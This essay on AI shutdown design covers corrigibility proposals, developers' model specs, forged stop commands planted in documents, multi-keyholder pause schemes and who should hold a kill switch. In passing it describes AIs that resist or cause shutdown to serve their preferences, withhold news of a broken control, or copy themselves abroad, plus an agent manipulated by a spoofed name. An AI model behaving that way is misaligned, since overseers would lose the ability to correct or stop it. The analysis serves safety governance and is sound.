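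An AI with a complete ranking of outcomes will usually rank staying on either above or below shutting down. It therefore gains by preventing a press of the shutdown button if it prefers to stay on, or by causing one if it prefers to shut down. The developer could try to make the two outcomes exactly equal in value, but a small change in circumstances would make the AI prefer one of them again. Patience makes the problem worse, because an AI that cares more about the distant future will sacrifice more now to influence whether the button is pressed.

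Thornley proposes training agents that have no preference between outcomes in which shutdown comes at different times. Such an agent wouldn't give anything up to delay a shutdown or bring it forward. While running, it could still prefer doing its work well to doing it badly.

This approach takes the button as given, whoever holds it. In the running example, "pressing the button" means that three signatures reach the gate, so an AI that didn't interfere with the button would also have to avoid interfering with any of the seven keyholders' decisions. Indifference to shutdown also gives the AI no reason to protect the button. If it noticed that a cable fault had cut off four keyholders, it might have no reason to tell anyone.

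### Absolute priority and corrigibility as the only goal

Benavoli and colleagues propose giving stop commands absolute priority. Under such a rule, an AI first checks which of its options comply with a stop command, and considers its task only when choosing among those. The task's value can never justify disobedience, even if the AI or a persuasive user argues that the task is too important to interrupt.

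If the developer gave stop commands absolute priority even when the AI only might have missed one, the AI might never do any work. Even a one-in-a-million chance of a missed command would outweigh its entire task, so it would spend all its time checking. The developer can avoid this by limiting the priority to commands that the gate has delivered. But whoever controls the gate can then always stop the AI, so absolute priority makes the rules about valid signatures more important.

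Harms (2024), in *CAST: Corrigibility as Singular Target*, argues that corrigibility should be an AI's only goal. Such an AI would try to help its principal, the person or group in charge, understand it and correct its flaws. Shutdown may conflict with another AI's goals, but this AI would have no other goals to weigh against obedience. Harms also argues that an only roughly corrigible AI would help its principal make it more corrigible. Unlike an indifferent AI, it would report the cable fault.

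A commenter in the forum discussion *Claude's new constitution* gives a related reason for keeping an AI's goals simple. If a system has complicated goals, its developers can't treat its failure to cooperate as a clear warning sign. An AI whose only goal was to cooperate would clearly be faulty if it ignored a stop command with three valid signatures. But if it also had moral values, its developers might wonder whether it had refused for a good reason.

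The drawback is that an AI with no other values has nothing to restrain it if the wrong people take charge, so it would help five corrupt keyholders as readily as five honest ones. It also needs to know who its principal is, which is unclear when three keyholders want to stop it and four want it to continue. The developer can resolve this by naming the three-of-seven rule itself as the authority on stops. Harms's argument is stronger as a case that such an AI would not overrule its keyholders than as a case that it would be safe from misuse by them.

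### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a news report that compares it with the August version, OpenAI's models must now remain corrigible: they must cooperate when authorized people monitor, correct, replace or shut them down, and they must obey instructions to pause or abandon work. They may not hide relevant information or obstruct correction, even indirectly. A model that disagrees with an authorized decision should raise its concerns through legitimate channels. OpenAI's reason is that the model's judgment may be wrong even when the model is confident.

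No developer or user can override these "root"-level rules. The August version already barred models from aiming to evade shutdown, but it had no separate principle on cooperating with oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, welcomes the new section and notes a rule against getting around restrictions by delegating work. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

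OpenAI's chain of command could settle a dispute among keyholders wrongly. The chain ranks instructions by their source, with OpenAI above developers and developers above users. In the 2025 version, a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level if the two conflict. Suppose all seven keyholders write to the AI as ordinary users. At 10:00, three tell it to stop, and at 10:01, one tells it to carry on. Under that rule, the AI should carry on. To prevent this, the developer has to put the three-of-seven rule in its own higher-ranking instructions or, better, in the gate.

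The 2025 version also required every agreed task to have a shutdown timer, after which the model would stop until someone confirmed a new scope. Any sub-agents had to respect stop-work requests too. Before an irreversible step, the model was supposed to prepare for an abrupt shutdown, for example by backing up data and recording what it had done. These precautions make it less disruptive to obey a doubtful stop command.

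However, the October 2026 version moved the rule on limiting side effects from the root level to the user level, as 日本時事新聞 reports, so users can explicitly override it. A developer who wants the AI to pause irreversible steps after two signatures shouldn't rely on the model's default caution.

The new version also requires models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even if the task looks like a test, unless somebody explicitly tells them otherwise. This should make shutdown drills more informative, because an AI that behaves well only when it recognizes a drill may not stop in an emergency. These rules describe how models should behave, however, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as admitting that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

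Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* (January 2026) similarly warns that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as the company intends. It asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee, correct or shut down AI. If Anthropic itself tells Claude to pause or stop, Claude should comply, though it can openly disagree. Claude should also be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic.

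That suspicion protects Claude against a forged stop, but a genuine one then needs some proof of its origin. The final authority is also a single company, so if Anthropic wanted seven keyholders from different institutions to be able to stop Claude, it would have to delegate that power to them.

### When in doubt, stop

Many people would tell an AI to stop whenever it is unsure, and a simple calculation supports them. If a failed stop does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary one, the AI minimizes expected harm by stopping whenever the chance that a command is genuine is above about 1%.

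However, that chance depends on how many false commands people send. Suppose that once in a hundred years, an engineer who has been locked out of the company's systems types a genuine plea to stop into a file that the AI reads. Suppose also that the AI reads 1,000 documents a day and that one in 100,000 contains a planted stop command. The AI would read between three and four forgeries a year, and the chance that any given message was genuine would be 0.27%. Stopping each time would do more harm than ignoring them all. If attackers learned that planted messages stopped the AI, they would plant more, and the chance would fall further. Under the signature rule, attackers would have to steal three keys to forge a stop command.

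An AI can tolerate more forged commands if it pauses instead of stopping, because a pause does less harm. Suppose a ten-minute pause does a hundredth as much harm as an unnecessary stop and would prevent 90% of the harm in a real emergency. Pausing for every planted message is then worthwhile as long as there are fewer than about 90 a year. But an attacker who can plant 144 a day, one every ten minutes, can keep the AI paused permanently.

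The AI's response should depend on how hard the evidence is to forge. A stop command written in a document is easy to forge, so the AI should report it and keep working unless it finds independent signs of danger. An attacker would have to steal two keys or coerce their holders to produce two valid signatures, so two valid signatures justify a pause. The gate should allow only one pause for each pair of signatures and alert all seven keyholders when the pause begins. If the two signatures are forged, their real owners will then have ten minutes to say so.

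## Should any single party be able to halt a powerful AI?

Two valid signatures on a stop command can justify a short pause, but in some emergencies only one keyholder will be able to sign. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, write that it remains "dangerously unclear" who should use an AI kill switch, what it should shut off and when using it is justified. Someone who can pause an AI for an hour has far less power than someone who can keep it off, so whether one party should be able to act alone may depend on which of these powers it would have.

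### The case for one signature

The best argument for letting one person stop an AI is that some harm is fast and permanent. A company can restart an AI that was stopped needlessly, but it may never find all the copies of an AI that has spread to outside computers. Under the earlier assumptions, a stop that needs three of the seven keyholders fails to take effect within ten minutes 2.9% of the time, compared with 0.02% for a stop that needs only one.

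The person who sees the danger may also have no authority to act. Perez imagines an AI agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person present is a child with no account on the system. Perez proposes that the law require physical equipment to have a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use without a password. That suits an oven because the danger is visible and the stop affects only the oven. Someone watching a frontier AI's logs at night needs some training to recognize an emergency. This justifies limiting the power to selected people, but not making them wait for colleagues.

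A stop key is also less dangerous than a key that authorizes actions, because its holder can't use it to make the AI move money or attack a computer network.

One objection is that a person acting alone and in a hurry will often act on poor information. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that people would have to decide when to pull the lever, perhaps before they had all the facts. But the AI keeps running while people wait for the facts, and briefly pausing it gives them time to find out more.

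### The most mistaken judgment decides

A group of honest, well-informed people can still stop an AI too often if any one of them can do it alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. For example, many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, which had almost none. It took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two in 1859 and reportedly thought a few could do little harm. Rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

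In the model, N people each estimate the value of an initiative, which here is stopping the AI. The true value is V. Each person's estimate is V plus a random error, and each goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If F(x) is the chance that an error is no greater than x, the chance that one person wrongly favors a harmful stop is

p = 1 − F(−V)

and the chance that at least one of the N people does so is

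P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose the errors in people's estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the stop is mildly harmful, with a value of −1. Each person then has a 16% chance of thinking the stop is a good idea. The chance that somebody stops the AI is about 50% with four people and 70% with seven. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards stopping. The stop happens too often because one positive estimate is enough to trigger it, and the highest estimate in a group tends to be too high.

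The table applies the same figures to different thresholds. The last column shows the opposite mistake, for a stop with a value of +1.

| Approvals needed to stop | Harmful stop goes ahead | Beneficial stop fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 70% | under 0.001% |
| 2 of 7 | 31% | 0.01% |
| 3 of 7 | 8.5% | 0.2% |
| 4 of 7 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.2% | 8.5% |

High thresholds have their own version of the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when any member can block an initiative, the member with the most pessimistic estimate of its value decides, and the group does too little. If a stop needed all seven signatures, one keyholder who underestimated the danger could keep the AI running.

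The table makes low thresholds look worse than they are because it assumes that all seven keyholders answer in time. If each has only a 70% chance of answering, a beneficial stop fails 11% of the time when three approvals are required and 0.2% of the time when one is required. A failed stop may also be much worse than a false one, but by the earlier calculation, requiring one approval is better than requiring two only if a failed stop is about 1,800 times as bad.

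Keyholders can counteract the curse by demanding stronger evidence before they act alone. In one example, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four people should act only if they estimate the value of acting to be above 1, instead of above zero. For our mildly harmful stop, this reduces the chance that at least one of four keyholders goes ahead from 50% to 9%. But it also raises the chance that all four fail to make a mildly beneficial stop from 0.06% to 6%. Keyholders would still act in an obvious catastrophe, but they would be more likely to miss a real emergency that is hard to recognize.

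### When somebody can undo the stop

Bostrom and colleagues say that the unilateralist's curse is milder when an action can be undone. People still waste effort undoing mistakes, some harm may occur before anyone notices, and people who disagree may keep reversing one another. An hour's pause limits most of these problems. It also makes the keyholders' decision easier, because they only have to judge whether the evidence is worth an hour of investigation and can decide whether the AI should stay off once they know more.

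However, restarting the AI does not necessarily undo everything the stop caused. If an AI monitors patients, they may come to harm during an hour without it. A longer stop can also have effects that outlast it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blowout in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and that two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

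A stop is reversible in practice only if the AI has a safe state to stop in, the outage does little harm, and enough keyholders are available to restart it. A test run usually meets these conditions. An AI that runs a power grid may not, and in that case one person should be able to restrict what the AI does but not halt it, for example by blocking irreversible steps while routine control continues.

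### Theft and extortion

A key that can stop an AI by itself makes its holder a target. An extortionist can choose the keyholder who is easiest to frighten, so a one-person rule is only as secure as the least protected of the seven keyholders. With a threshold of three, the extortionist has to coerce three of them.

A thief who steals a stop key can demand a ransom for not using it, even though the key can't make the AI do anything. Suppose a hospital group would lose $1 million for every day without its AI and would need a month to replace it. A thief who could keep the AI off for that month could demand up to about $30 million, while one who could only pause it for an hour would threaten a loss of about $42,000. Limiting how long one key can stop the AI reduces the ransom more than any improvement in key storage.

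A shutdown key becomes more dangerous as it controls more systems. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece against mandatory switches, opens with a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control across the United States. If air traffic control depended on AI, a thief with the key to a universal switch could do similar damage. This is a good argument against one key for many systems, but a much weaker one against a key that pauses a single model for an hour.

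A keyholder under threat could sign with a second, secret key. The gate would pause the AI as it would for an ordinary request, so the extortionist would see it stop, but the gate would also warn the other six keyholders. They could then call the police and refuse to extend the pause.

None of this helps if the AI obeys people who have no key. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed a display name to match the owner's.

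### Leverage

Someone who holds a stop key legitimately can make the same threats as a thief. An official might tell the hospital group to drop a lawsuit or lose its AI. If the hospitals give in, the AI never stops, so the gate's records show nothing unusual. A stop key gives less power than a command key only while people can manage without the AI. Once they can't, whoever holds the key can command them by threatening to stop it.

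In June 2026, users in many countries lost access to Anthropic's models because of one government's order. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes Rozenshtein's conclusion that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when or by what standard to use it. Without a standard, a company cannot easily tell whether an order is a safety measure or a punishment.

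That worry is realistic. According to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*, the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic under a procurement law historically reserved for foreign adversaries. A federal judge found that this was probably unlawful retaliation in breach of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Although a blacklist is not a shutdown, the case shows that officials may use security powers against an AI company for reasons other than security, and why it is useful to have a court that can intervene.

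A few countries could acquire similar leverage over the rest of the world. A guest interviewed by Lawfare noted that the supply chain for AI chips is concentrated in a handful of democracies in East Asia, Europe and the United States, and proposed that they set rules for how others use the chips. The guest called this an extraordinary power and thought using it would be legitimate. Countries outside the group may disagree, especially if the rules include a way to turn the chips off.

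A party can benefit from stopping a rival's AI even without demanding a ransom. If two companies sell similar services, a day's outage at one sends customers to the other. If two countries use AI to defend their computer networks, pausing one country's AI for an hour could give the other an opening to attack. People trying to seize power in their own country could halt the AI systems their opponents rely on while keeping their own running.

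But if a president or chief executive were using an AI to take control illegally, a single keyholder outside their command could also halt the AI. If a shutdown required three approvals, the leader could prevent it by winning over or arresting five of the seven keyholders, whereas if one approval were enough, the leader would have to win over or arrest all seven.

The keyholders should therefore not all answer to the same employer or government, and none should compete with the AI's owner. The people affected can also reduce the leverage by depending less on the AI. Perez proposes legally requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an interruption, such as triaging patients or authorizing payments. If the hospital group could do that, it would lose less each day, and the threat to stop its AI would be much weaker.

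### Permission without action

Letting anyone stop a system does not guarantee that someone will. In the February 2026 accident mentioned earlier, at Davis station near Boston, everyone who passed the trapped man was allowed to press the escalator's stop button. The Nightly's *Escalator accident* quotes the transit authority as saying that anyone can stop an escalator in an emergency with the red button at the top or bottom. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about twelve people walked past and roughly 18 minutes went by before someone called the emergency number. Two riders briefly pulled at the man, Perez reports, but they didn't use the button. They may not have noticed or thought of it.

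In July the same escalator caught another rider's clothing. This time the person ahead pressed the button, and WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the rider escaped with a hand injury. Perez says the escalator stopped after about two minutes and notes that the transit authority had meanwhile run a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. The campaign may have helped, but two accidents are too few to tell, and in July someone able to help was right next to the button.

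Publicizing a stop control can also invite misuse. Washington's transit authority once avoided drawing attention to its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranks. It put up prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider.

Davis station is an extreme case. Perez cites research on video footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. Seven keyholders would also have to be very passive to do worse than one. If a single person on duty would act 70% of the time, seven people who could each act alone would do worse only if each one's chance of acting fell below 16%. That could happen if every keyholder saw that the other six had received the same alarm and assumed one of them was dealing with it. The remedy for the unilateralist's curse, which is for keyholders to be more reluctant to act alone, makes this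 more likely.

A developer can reduce the risk by always having one named keyholder on duty. That person should learn from the alarm that the decision is theirs and that nobody else has responded yet. If they don't answer within three minutes, the duty passes to the next person on a list. The other keyholders can still pause the AI at any time.

Even people with a clear duty to act may not do so. Pilots must break off a landing and try again if their approach to the runway is unstable, and they know exactly who has to decide. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation report that found pilots break off only about 3% of unstable approaches. Airlines and manufacturers have responded with automatic warnings that are hard to ignore. Keyholders therefore need to practice pausing the real system so that it feels routine.

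### Fear of blame

A keyholder may recognize an emergency and still hesitate because a false stop could end their career. If a failed stop does 100 times as much harm as a false one, then by the earlier calculation a keyholder should stop the AI when the chance of a real emergency is above about 1%. But if a keyholder expects to be fired for a false stop and would suffer equally for a failed one, it is in their interest to wait until an emergency is more likely than not. If all seven keyholders would share the blame for a failed stop equally, that threshold rises to 88% for each of them.

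Existing law protects people who refuse to take part in something dangerous, or who report it, better than people who stop it. Perez describes several examples from the United States:

- Workers may refuse work that they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury.
- After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge order one.
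- California and Connecticut prohibit frontier AI developers from retaliating against safety employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

The AI laws protect an employee who writes a report but don't clearly protect one who pauses the model. A law or contract could close this gap by protecting any keyholder who honestly and reasonably believed a pause was necessary, given what they knew at the time. The keyholder would keep their job and key, and the developer would bear the cost of the outage. The protection would not cover someone who knew the alarm was false or had bet against the developer's shares.

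Keyholders who honestly refuse to stop the AI also need protection from blame. If only those who stopped it were protected, keyholders would have a reason to stop it at every alarm.

Railways let anyone trigger an emergency stop but penalize people who abuse that power. In London it is an offense to activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause". Penalties don't eliminate abuse, however. According to Perez, one British train operator counted 219 malicious uses of passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Keyholders are easier to hold responsible than passengers because every stop command carries its sender's signature, while it may be impossible to find out who pressed an escalator button.

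### One to pause, three to extend, five to restart

A developer can divide the power to stop so that it grows with the number of people who agree.

| Keyholders who sign | What they can do | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| One | Pause the AI for an hour | The AI resumes after the hour unless three keyholders have extended the pause |
| Three | Keep the AI off | Five keyholders approve a restart |
| Five | Restart the AI, or end a one-hour pause early | Somebody signs a new pause |

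The main advantage is that the AI is already off while the keyholders discuss what to do. Suppose one of the seven pauses it and wants to extend the pause, which takes two more signatures. If each of the other six has a 70% chance of signing within ten minutes, there is a 1.1% chance that fewer than two will. They can use the rest of the hour to read the logs or reach colleagues who missed the first message.

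The automatic restart departs from the rule for industrial machines, under which somebody has to give a separate start command. Without the automatic restart, a single keyholder could keep the AI off for much longer than an hour, because it would stay off until five others agreed to restart it.

Honest mistakes would cause little downtime under this arrangement. If each keyholder has a 1% chance per year of pausing the AI by mistake, the expected outage is about four minutes a year. Ambiguous alarms would cause more. Suppose one occurs each month, stopping the AI would be mildly harmful, and keyholders err at the rates in the model of the unilateralist's curse. About eight times a year, at least one keyholder would pause the AI for an hour, and about once a year, three would extend the pause.

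A stubborn or malicious keyholder could sign a new pause every hour. The single-use rule described earlier prevents this if a keyholder who has paused the AI needs three others to renew their power to pause it. If the warning was reasonable, the others can renew that power the same day, even if it proved to be a false alarm.

Three mistaken keyholders are a bigger problem, because they can extend the pause and then veto a restart for as long as they like. Perez proposes that government stop orders expire unless officials renew them with fresh evidence. The keyholders could adopt a similar rule that requires the three to sign again each week and give their reasons. If they didn't, the restart threshold would fall from five to four. Four keyholders would still have to approve a restart, so the AI would never come back on just because nobody had answered.

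A thief with one key could cause a single one-hour outage, after which the keyholders could replace the key. In the meantime, any of the other six keyholders could still pause the AI. But the thief could choose the worst hour, perhaps by pausing an AI that protects a hospital's network just before breaking into the network. One signature should not be enough to suspend the defensive work of an AI like that.

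If a thief had three keys, the outcome would depend on whether the owners still had theirs. If the thief had copied the keys, the thief could halt the AI, but the seven owners could still sign to replace the keys. If the thief had taken the only copies, the four remaining keyholders would be too few to approve a replacement or a restart, so a false stop would last until successors took over. In either case, the thief couldn't make the AI do anything else.

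The design as described fails when only one keyholder is awake. Suppose she pauses the AI at three in the morning and nobody else answers. At four it resumes, and she has already used her one pause. The developer can fix this by letting the AI resume only after at least three other keyholders confirm they have seen the alarm. The pause would then last through the night if necessary. This rule would rarely prolong a false pause. If each of the other six has a 91% chance of answering within twenty minutes, as assumed earlier, the chance that fewer than three do so is about 0.08%.

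This change has the same weakness as renewable permission, because someone who holds one key and blocks the other keyholders' messages can extend the pause beyond an hour. It is therefore a poor choice for a service that people can't go without for a night.

A lone keyholder may be right to pause the AI and still fail to keep it paused. If the others wake up, read misleading logs and decline to extend the pause, the AI resumes after an hour. She has a real but uncertain chance of persuading two of six people in that time.

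### A company, a state or an international body

A company can usually halt its own AI faster than anyone else can. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, told Hall that at a local level you "literally unplug a cable". Vermeer doubts whether companies would do it, because a shutdown costs them money and helps their competitors. Perez adds that the developer designs the safety tests and interprets the results, and has a financial interest in keeping the model running.

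In August 2026, for example, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Perez reports that OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, but continued to develop it. That may have been the right decision, but the company was the only judge of it.

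One person at a company should be able to pause a test run, since a mistaken pause does little harm. For models with many customers, at least one of the people who can order a one-hour pause should be independent of the company. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to host outside evaluators with the same access as employees and the right to publish what they find. Giving one of these evaluators a pause key would let them act on a danger before writing about it.

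A state can stop companies that won't stop on their own, but it also has the most to gain from using that power as leverage. South Korea's law lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The unilateralist's curse gets stronger as more agencies hold this power. With twenty agencies and the error rates used above, at least one would order a mildly harmful shutdown 97% of the time, though the imminent-harm requirement should make mistakes much rarer than that. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act avoids this problem by giving the decision to one official, but the decision then depends on that official's judgment and motives.

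Other US safety laws limit what an official can do alone. As Perez explains, a workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the site. The Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order. The environmental regulator can issue its own order when going to court is impracticable, but the order lasts at most sixty days. An AI law could let one official order a halt for two days and require court approval for anything longer. Perez would also require each order to include the reasons for it and the conditions for restarting, and would give those affected a prompt review.

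An international body would make it harder for one country to halt a rival's AI for its own advantage, but it might rarely act if it needed several governments to agree. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution, as Bostrom and colleagues note in discussing the unilateralist's curse. If each member independently supported a justified stop 90% of the time, all five would support it only 59% of the time. But without a veto, powerful countries might refuse to join.

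An international body would also depend on others to carry out its orders. From late 2008, antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain Conficker, a computer worm spreading worldwide. One participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", because they would quit.

Countries can sometimes stop a technology almost worldwide without a common authority. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, European and other regulators followed on 12 March, and the United States followed on 13 March. Each regulator controlled only its own airspace, so a mistake by the first would have disrupted only flights there. This avoids the worst of the unilateralist's curse, in which one mistaken party decides for everyone. The same approach would work for a commercial AI service if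 the company could cut off one country's users without affecting the rest, which Anthropic could not do in June. It would not work for an AI that was copying itself across borders, because the copies in the slowest country would keep running.
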